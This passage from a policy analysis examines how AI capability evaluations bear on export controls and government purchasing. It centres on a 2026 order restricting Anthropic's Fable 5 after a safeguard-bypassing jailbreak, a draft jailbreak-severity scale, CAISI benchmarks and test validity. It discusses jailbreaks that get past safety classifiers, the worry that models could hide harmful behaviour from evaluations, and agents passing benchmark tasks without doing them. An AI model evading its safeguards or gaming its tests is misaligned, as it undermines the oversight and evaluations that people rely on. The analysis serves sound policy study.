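Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until June 30, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

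Anthropic made several promises in return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and address them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

### The evidence behind the order

Anthropic has published far more about the evidence than the government has, so most of the technical details come from a company with a strong interest in the outcome.

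In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other available models could find them without any bypass. The fuller account of June 30 adds that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

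By then Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with weaker models. It reported that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among those that could also find the vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

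The strength of this argument from availability depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models are American, so their results show that restricting Fable 5 alone made little difference while those models remained on sale. Washington could in principle restrict them too. Kimi K2.7 is much better evidence of foreign availability because it comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. If it can do the same work, an American licence requirement does not keep that capability from Chinese intelligence.

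The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Even if weaker models match Fable 5 on a handful of easy problems, the same technique might work on harder ones that only a Mythos-level model can solve. A better test would use the bypass to try Fable 5 on tasks that Mythos 5 completes and the other available models fail. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test.

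Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure, the model comparison and CAISI's verdict all come from Anthropic. If CAISI did think that highly of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with a worldwide order.

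The government has given little detail about its reasons for the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that it was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) quotes no test results from him. Kessler also said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this letter had no interagency review.

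Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls was similarly brief. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not explain how the risks had changed.

The strongest claim against Anthropic comes from Fox Business, which relied partly on unnamed officials. It reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If true, this would justify serious concern, but it flatly contradicts Anthropic's description. The only outside expert who has commented on the researchers' report sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers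 had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Although Anthropic had given her the report, she had read it before commenting.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about Amazon's technique. Officials may hold classified results that would change this, but nobody outside government can check them.

The order was triggered by a finding about safeguards, not by a score on a capability suite. The new classifier in place by June 30 did not change the underlying model's capabilities, so a suite run with safeguards removed would have given much the same result that day as on June 9, when Anthropic released the model, or June 12, when the order arrived. Capability still mattered to the administration, since an official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. The official gave no figure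 for that bar. Officials seem to have accepted a model above it as long as its safeguards held or its users were few and known, which would explain why Mythos 5, the less protected version, came back first.

According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they skip the review in Executive Order 14409. This comes close to penalizing developers for skipping a review that is formally voluntary.

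### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

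A finding gets a score on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other available models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
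- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then use judgement to raise the level, for example if the technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0.

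Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore includes something like foreign availability, but it counts any tool an attacker can get, wherever it comes from.

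The scale could help a regulator by making both sides state their baseline. On Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would have a capability gain of zero and therefore rate CJS-0. If the technique did unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, its capability gain would be at or near the maximum. Testers could then address the disagreement by checking whether the jailbroken model does anything that other available models can't.

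The draft doesn't link any level to an export restriction, so a government can't use it to determine when to act. The developer may also choose the baseline and do the scoring. Because the draft rates one jailbreak at a time, a regulator would need other evidence to judge how well a model's safeguards work overall.

The scale also poorly suits the kind of user named in the June order. It rates a jailbreak as less severe if it takes skill and many attempts, which makes sense for common criminals. A foreign intelligence service has skilled staff and plenty of time, so the same difficulty offers much less protection. An export authority would probably need to give much more weight to capability gain and much less to ease of weaponization.

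### Measuring computing power instead

Export officials have usually preferred to base controls on a quantity that exporters can calculate. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security created a new control category for the weights of advanced closed models. The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to JD Supra. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Exporting such weights anywhere would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

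The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Restricting a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. The exemption would have automatically covered more powerful closed models as open models improved. But to rely on it, an exporter would have had to establish which of two models was more powerful, which is harder to determine than the amount of computing used in training.

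The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Even if the rule had been in force, its limit on model weights would not have covered ordinary use of Fable 5, because users abroad received only the model's answers.

The November rule that replaced it requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised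 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. Such a rule can slow the training of rival models abroad, but it does not limit what foreign users may ask American models.

Limits on computing power have a discouraging history. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Ordinary commercial machines kept getting faster, so the government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS by January 2002, about 27 times the 1996 level. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

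In December 2000 Congress's auditor, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers together and get more power than the limit allowed on one machine. It also considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers to control. In 2002 it found that the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without fully assessing the military uses of the computers that would no longer be controlled.

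A limit on training compute would probably become outdated in much the same way. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit misses a growing number of dangerous models each year, while more ordinary products cross it. Raising the limit would exclude some of those products but miss even more of the dangerous models. Capability tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model can do, although officials would have to keep updating the comparison with other models.

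### When the evaluation is itself an export

Export law can require a licence to run a capability test or share its results. The June order, for example, covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the exemption of June 26 applied only to Mythos 5, they needed a licence to use Fable 5 until June 30, while the company was working on its new classifier. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and under the letter its foreign testers would have needed a licence to continue.

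Biological evaluations can fall under these rules even when the model is not controlled. Evaluators try to get a model to produce information that would help someone make a weapon, and they record the output. Information about producing dangerous pathogens or toxins can be controlled technology under the Export Administration Regulations. If the work concerns agents modified for military use, the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) may apply.

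Public information is generally exempt from export controls, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that confidential test results usually wouldn't qualify. A model trained only on public data may not be exempt either, since it may combine published facts into something new.

Many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals, so the deemed export rule can apply several times in one evaluation. A Canadian researcher might write prompts about ricin, a British colleague might read a test protocol involving anthrax, and an academic from the EU might analyse the results. Each of these exchanges may count as an export. A first licence can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. Developers can wait, exclude foreign experts and accept a weaker test, or risk civil and criminal penalties.

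The burden is often lighter for technology under the Commerce Department's rules. Some transfers need no licence if they go to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. ITAR has no comparable exemption for biological agents, even for close allies such as Britain and Canada.

American evaluators also face uncertainty about whether testing a model could count as a prohibited service. US persons may not knowingly provide a service that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good-faith testing should not count, but they note that BIS had given no explicit guidance as of December 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

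Export law also gives developers a reason to test their models, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled biological information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exempting only approved organisations doing genuine evaluations, since a blanket exemption for AI companies would weaken that incentive. The conditions might include screening staff, limiting foreign participants to those from low-risk countries, and keeping records for government review.

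That seems a sensible compromise, although existing licences can already meet part of the need. Both departments can authorise repeated transfers to the same foreign specialists for several years, which suits a developer with a stable testing team. Such licences are much less useful if a developer discovers ten days before a release that it needs a virologist from Brazil, which is not in the Australia Group.

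## Choosing and excluding models for government purchase

A government buyer has to decide whether an AI product is acceptable and whether it is better than its rivals for the job. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide only some of the evidence needed for either decision. They may show that a model can break into a simulated company network, but not where the vendor stores an agency's documents or whether the model summarises benefit claims accurately.

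The same result can also support opposite decisions about release and purchase. A high cyber score is a reason for caution before a public release, but it may be an agency's best reason to buy a tool for checking its own software. If the score is low, officials have less reason to worry about release, but the agency will look for another vendor.

Buyers also rarely purchase a model on its own. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) point out in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* that public benchmarks score a model in a fixed test set-up, while organisations buy platforms whose memory, tools and controls largely determine how well the product works. Two vendors can build on the same model and sell products of very different quality.

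### From test to contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) offered the leading American models to agencies before it had any agreement with CAISI. In August 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, GSA's head of purchasing said the agency wanted truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias. OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking accreditation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, and in the meantime their models were available to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

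GSA also runs USAi, a secure platform launched in 2025 where agencies can try and compare AI tools. According to MeriTalk, these include chat assistants, code generators and document summarisers. On March 18, 2026, CAISI and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding to improve testing on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the goal as better methods for evaluating "performance, security, and functionality" in agencies' real work. Evaluating these qualities is quite different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

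Most of what the memorandum promises has yet to be done. CAISI is to contribute guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA says the two bodies will also write checklists for other agencies. GSA describes itself as choosing the benchmarks and running the tests with CAISI's support, whereas MeriTalk describes CAISI as doing this work itself. Neither agency's announcement sets a minimum score for models or requires agencies to test a product before buying it.

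The binding requirements are in a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which GSA rewrote twice in 2026. The March 6 draft would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems" and banned components made or controlled by non-US entities. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government run automated assessments of a system and suspend it for breaking "Unbiased AI Principles". Those assessments would have been the closest thing in the clause to an evaluation with consequences, but they concerned political bias rather than dangerous capabilities.

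After heavy criticism from industry, GSA removed the ban on foreign components in a second draft in June. Edwards (2026) writes in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause* that this draft drew on an executive order and on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy across the government. The final version of September 28 also dropped the bias principles. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

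The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since October 19. Despite Mondaq's title, it is not yet a final rule. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* calls it a class deviation, a departure from the standard acquisition rules, and says that formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature of the product and either receives government data directly or produces it. Contractors must:

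- keep government data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, unless the contracting officer consents to something else
- separate that data from other customers' data, and not use it to train models without express authorisation
- make as much use as possible of systems developed and operated in the United States
- disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request
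- give the agency a record of the steps a system takes, such as searches or actions by an agent
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it.

Neither MeriTalk nor the law firms that have analysed the final clause mention a required capability test. However, The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause requires notice of changes to a model. Without notice, an agency that evaluated a product in March may be using a different model by June and not know that its evaluation is out of date. A contractor that builds on someone else's model remains responsible for compliance, even though it may depend on the model's developer to tell it about changes.

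An agency buying through GSA in late 2026 has firm rules about data and suppliers, but a common way of testing is still only planned. The agency can ask vendors for evaluation results or run tests on USAi, but it has to decide for itself how much weight to give the results.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models are the most detailed test results that an American agency can get from its own government without a security clearance. In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists nine benchmarks, one of them internal, although DeepLearning.AI counted ten.

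| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
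| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. In PortBench, the model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train on its questions. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen it.

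The combined score comes from a statistical method developed for school exams, item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the chance of success is

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead, would solve it about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, would solve it about 93% of the time.

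CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put the model about two months behind, near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Training on public test questions could explain part of the difference, as could DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks to report. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which is good protection against selective reporting.

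Individual benchmark results are more useful to a buyer than the combined score. The models' maths scores are close, all at least 90%, and V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three tests. But V4 Pro falls well behind on cyber, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and a single ability score can't show that difference. CAISI also gives each of the five domains equal weight, although an agency that wants help with software has no reason to care as much about olympiad mathematics as about coding.

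V4 Pro does best on price. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved. An agency also pays for failed attempts and for the staff time needed to notice them, so its real costs could be quite different.

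The cyber result needs particular caution. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% from a subset of the challenges. It also limited each attempt to one million weighted tokens and used a standard agent program. Those choices make the comparison between models fair, but stronger elicitation might raise any of the scores.

The V4 Pro evaluation reports capability and cost but no tests of security or censorship. An earlier CAISI assessment, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered both and found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on security, performance and cost. The cost finding no longer held for V4 Pro, at least against GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer would also need to know whether the security finding had changed, which the newer evaluation does not show.

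### Excluding a vendor by origin

By the time CAISI's evaluation was a few months old, civilian agencies could no longer buy V4 Pro at any price. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order on July 24, 2026, that excludes DeepSeek and its affiliates from civilian federal purchasing and requires agencies to remove their products. The notice appeared in the Federal Register only on October 20. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter June 26, but several other accounts give the July date.)

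The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude technology products that threaten the security of its systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists the main reasons: DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, collects personal information when users open accounts, and could give the Chinese authorities what federal employees type. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. No published account lists a CAISI score among the reasons.

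These reasons apply much more strongly to DeepSeek's own app and website than to its downloadable weights. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based chips without using DeepSeek's service, and an agency that did the same on American servers would not ordinarily send its prompts to China. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited concerned the app. The removal requirement still covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, wherever they run.

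Contractors must also act on the order. Under standard acquisition clauses, those with affected civilian contracts must check for DeepSeek products in what they supply or use to perform the work, including products from subcontractors. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says they have three business days to report anything they find. Agencies can ask for an exception, for example if removal would disrupt an essential function. ExecutiveGov puts the deadline 60 days after the order was issued, which would have been September 22, four weeks before the public notice.

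The CHINA FIREWALL Act would extend exclusion to the rest of China's AI industry. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Nick LaLota, formally introduced it in the House on October 1. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5, covering the announcement in September, described a ban on all Chinese-developed models. A ban limited to open-weight models would leave out closed models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, even though those raise the more obvious data risk.

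On either description, the bill would exclude models by nationality, regardless of their security test results. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, took a similar approach. It would have barred models from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the Office of Management and Budget approved an exception, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. An amendment text posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August defined "foreign adversary" using the existing statutory term "covered nation", so an official would apply the definition by consulting the statute.

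Politicians do cite capability findings in this debate, but if strong and weak results both count in favour of exclusion, the results do not decide whether a model is excluded. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called it highly alarming that a Chinese open-weight model had reportedly matched leading American systems at finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's earlier assessment presented DeepSeek's models as a possible risk partly because of their security shortcomings.

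There is a reasonable argument for choosing models without using evaluations. A test can only find what its designers look for, and a developer hiding a harmful behaviour would try to keep ordinary tests from detecting it. In a November investigative report, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that Chinese models may acquire functions that conventional security evaluations fail to detect, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They urged the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek. A rule based on origin is also easy to apply, and a vendor can tell whether it qualifies before it bids.

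However, a model's origin can be hard to establish. The same investigation found that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had built its main proprietary model on a base model from Moonshot AI in China. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would probably keep agencies from buying Anysphere's model, but only if someone told them about the base model. Some of DHS's complaints about DeepSeek, such as its collection of personal data, could also apply to American products, as CyberScoop notes, and a rule based on origin would not cover those products.

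Barring a foreign service that sends government data to an adversary's jurisdiction seems easy to justify, since no benchmark result would stop the data transfer. The case for barring a foreign model is weaker when its weights are open and an agency runs it on its own servers for unimportant work. The remaining worry is a hidden flaw, which might matter a great deal if the model edits code but hardly at all if it tidies up the minutes of a public meeting.

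Purchasing rules are more modest than a general ban. Outlook India cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks that banning freely downloadable models could conflict with constitutional protection for speech. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggest procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese AI, along with published findings about security risks. CAISI's evaluations would be useful as such findings, because private buyers could read them and decide for themselves.

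South Korea has also restricted DeepSeek without relying on capability results. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The block covered use at work and did not rank DeepSeek against other products.

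The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 had even less to do with testing. It arose from a contract dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military uses of its models. An agency has good reason to buy elsewhere if a vendor forbids the use it intends, but no capability score could have settled a disagreement over permitted uses. Anyone who marked Claude down in another purchase because they read the designation as a security finding would be treating a contract dispute as evidence about the product.

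### Gates first, then scores

Buyers often combine their ratings of a product into a weighted average. This works for qualities that can make up for one another, such as speed and price, but not for requirements that a product has to meet, because a high enough rating elsewhere can hide a failure to meet them.

Suppose an agency wants a tool to find vulnerabilities in its own code. It gives 50% of the marks for finding vulnerabilities, 30% for data security and 20% for price. Two invented products get these marks out of 100:

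| Product | Finding vulnerabilities (50%) | Data security (30%) | Price (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 30 | 90 | 74.5 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 65 | 72.0 |

Product A wins with a data security mark of 30, which it received because it copies the agency's code to servers the agency has not approved. Under the GSA clause, this copying would generally need the contracting officer's written consent. The agency would be buying a tool that finds security flaws in its systems and stores a description of them outside the agency's control.

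Giving security more weight does not reliably fix this. If security counts for 35% and the other two criteria share the rest in the same proportion as before, B wins by 72.6 to 71.3. But if A's vendor improved its detection and cut its price enough to earn full marks for both, A would score 75.5 and win again without improving its security.

The remedy is to apply gates before scoring. A gate is a pass-or-fail requirement, and a product that fails one is excluded whatever its other merits. The agency then compares the remaining products on a weighted score. If approved data storage is a gate, A drops out before the agency totals the scores. Given A's excellent vulnerability score, it might still be worth asking its vendor for a version that runs on approved servers.

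After a trial at a global bank, Ali and colleagues proposed a procedure of this kind for companies in regulated industries. The trial showed how unreliable the scoring stage can be. A panel of bank staff watched demonstrations of ten AI agent platforms and scored each from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including planning, memory and ease of use. The platforms fell into three clear groups, which stayed the same when the researchers changed how much each quality counted.

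That stability is only limited reassurance, because changing the weights makes little difference when the marks rise and fall together. The nine sets of marks did so almost perfectly, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently different items vary together, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98. Memory and support for open technical standards are largely unrelated, so products from such different companies should not do equally well on both. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raised every mark, and estimate that the panel measured about one and a half qualities instead of nine.

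They recommend asking vendors for specific evidence on each quality, such as records of the steps an agent took, and having separate specialists mark different qualities. They also recommend repeated runs to measure how often a system completes its task. The bank had not kept the individual judges' marks, so nobody could check how closely the judges agreed.

Independent test results like CAISI's can help with the scoring stage because a vendor's presentation cannot influence them, but the tests have to be relevant to what the agency is buying. For the vulnerability tool, the agency could reasonably use the cyber benchmark to draw up a shortlist and then try the finished products on its own code. GPT-5.5 would start well ahead of the other three models, based on CAISI's figures. For a tool that answers questions from the public, the cyber score would deserve little or no weight.

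A dangerous-capability result is a sensible reason to exclude a model only if the capability would create a risk in the agency's own use of it. A strong ability to exploit software might reasonably disqualify an AI agent meant to run unattended on a sensitive network, unless the agency can restrict the agent's access. The same ability is a much smaller problem in a chat assistant with no access to other systems.

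Each gate also reduces the number of eligible products, so an agency should use gates only for requirements it would enforce even against its favourite product. It has to state them precisely before the bids arrive. A vague requirement such as "adequate security" lets an evaluator pass a favourite and gives a losing vendor grounds for a bid protest. Both sides can check a requirement such as "stores all agency data on FedRAMP-authorised services".

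## Why a result that is valid for safety work may not support another decision

Regulators and government buyers now have to judge whether a test designed for one purpose can support a decision about something else. Specialists in educational testing have long dealt with the same problem. Their main American guidance is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by professional bodies for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, so a test can only be called valid for a particular use. A maths test that works well for placing pupils in courses may be a poor way to judge their teachers.

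Under the same guidance, anyone who uses a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary. So if the Commerce Department bases an export control on a developer's safety evaluation, the department must show that the evaluation supports the control, because the developer only had to show that it supported a safety decision.

Some theorists object that the definition mixes up what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Officials can treat these as separate questions, but they still need to answer both before restricting a model.

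### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, developed a method for checking a new use of a test. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) argued that the kind of evidence a test needs depends on the details of the interpretation. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) gives the fullest version of the method, in which the evaluator writes down every claim that leads from the test performance to the decision, then checks whether each claim holds.

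The claims fall under four inferences, which a driving test illustrates. The examiner watches a candidate drive and records the mistakes (scoring). The examiner then assumes the candidate would do about as well on other test routes (generalisation), and would drive safely alone, at night and in the rain (extrapolation). Finally, the examiner concludes the candidate should have a licence (decision). Careful scoring doesn't justify the licence if people who pass the test drive badly in the rain.

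Moderate weaknesses in several inferences can combine into a serious one. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) shows this for tests of AI agents by multiplying the shares of valid signal that remain after each stage. In his illustration, an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal when testers generate the tasks, 20% when they simulate the users or surroundings and 25% when they judge the results, which leaves at most 42%. Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and the 42% should not be taken literally, because he could not put a figure on the judging stage for any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula is still a useful warning against accepting an evaluation because each stage looks acceptable on its own.

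### One attack and four decisions

Suppose evaluators switch off a model's safeguards and give it a command line and a large budget. The model then completes a simulated attack on a company network, from the first break-in to the theft of a target file. Four decision-makers want to use this result.

| Decision | What the result has to support | Where the argument breaks | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
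| Safety: does the developer need stronger protection? | The model could carry out such an attack if nothing stopped it | No serious break if the scoring is sound | A check of the full record for cheating |
| Licence: may the public have the model? | Users could do serious harm with the released version | Extrapolation | Determined attempts to get the same attack past the released version's safeguards |
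| Export control: should foreign users lose access? | They would gain an ability they can't get elsewhere | Extrapolation and decision | Tests with expert operators, and the same attack with foreign and open models |
| Purchase: should an agency buy the product? | It would do the agency's own work better than its rivals | Generalisation | A trial of the finished product on the agency's code |

All four depend on the scoring. A scoring program that looks for the stolen file can't distinguish a model that broke in from one that found a copy someone had left in the test environment. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Someone should therefore read the record of the attack before anyone argues about what the result means.

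This result gives the developer most of what it needs for its safety decision. The developer wants to know whether the model could do serious damage without safeguards, and the model has just done something close to that. The developer can reasonably act on suspicion, so it does not first have to settle whether other networks are harder to attack, or whether a real company would have staff watching for intruders, which the simulated one lacked. It will need other evidence to find out whether the safeguards work.

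A licensing authority has to decide about the public version of the model, which has safeguards. The result is a good reason to examine those safeguards, but it doesn't show how well they work. The authority also needs evidence that refusing a licence would leave people safer, since refusal would keep the model from defenders too. Similarly, a school that holds back children who do badly on a readiness test needs evidence that the extra year helps them, as well as evidence that they would struggle without it.

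An export authority is worried about a different group of users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls tooling and operator skill crucial. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, used a commercially available model with custom software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A test with a standard agent program could therefore understate what a foreign intelligence service would achieve with the same model. But such a service already has skilled hackers and may gain less from the model than an amateur would, so officials can't safely guess whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

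When deciding, the authority also has to consider foreign availability. RUSI reports that some open models are approaching frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, although closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation work. The most useful comparison is therefore to have the best foreign and open models attempt the same simulated attack, with equally good tools and the same budget.

The agency's difficulty starts earlier in the chain, because it wants help with different tasks. An attacker needs only one way into a network, but a defender wants to find nearly all of them without wasting staff time on false reports, and then has to fix the flaws. A model that is very good with one type of flaw could succeed at the attack and still miss most of the others. The product's safeguards might also block legitimate security work that the tested version did.

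### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Results from tests without safeguards are best suited to questions about stolen weights. A thief who has copied a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the thief's version is quite similar to the one evaluators tested. The same reasoning applies to an open model.

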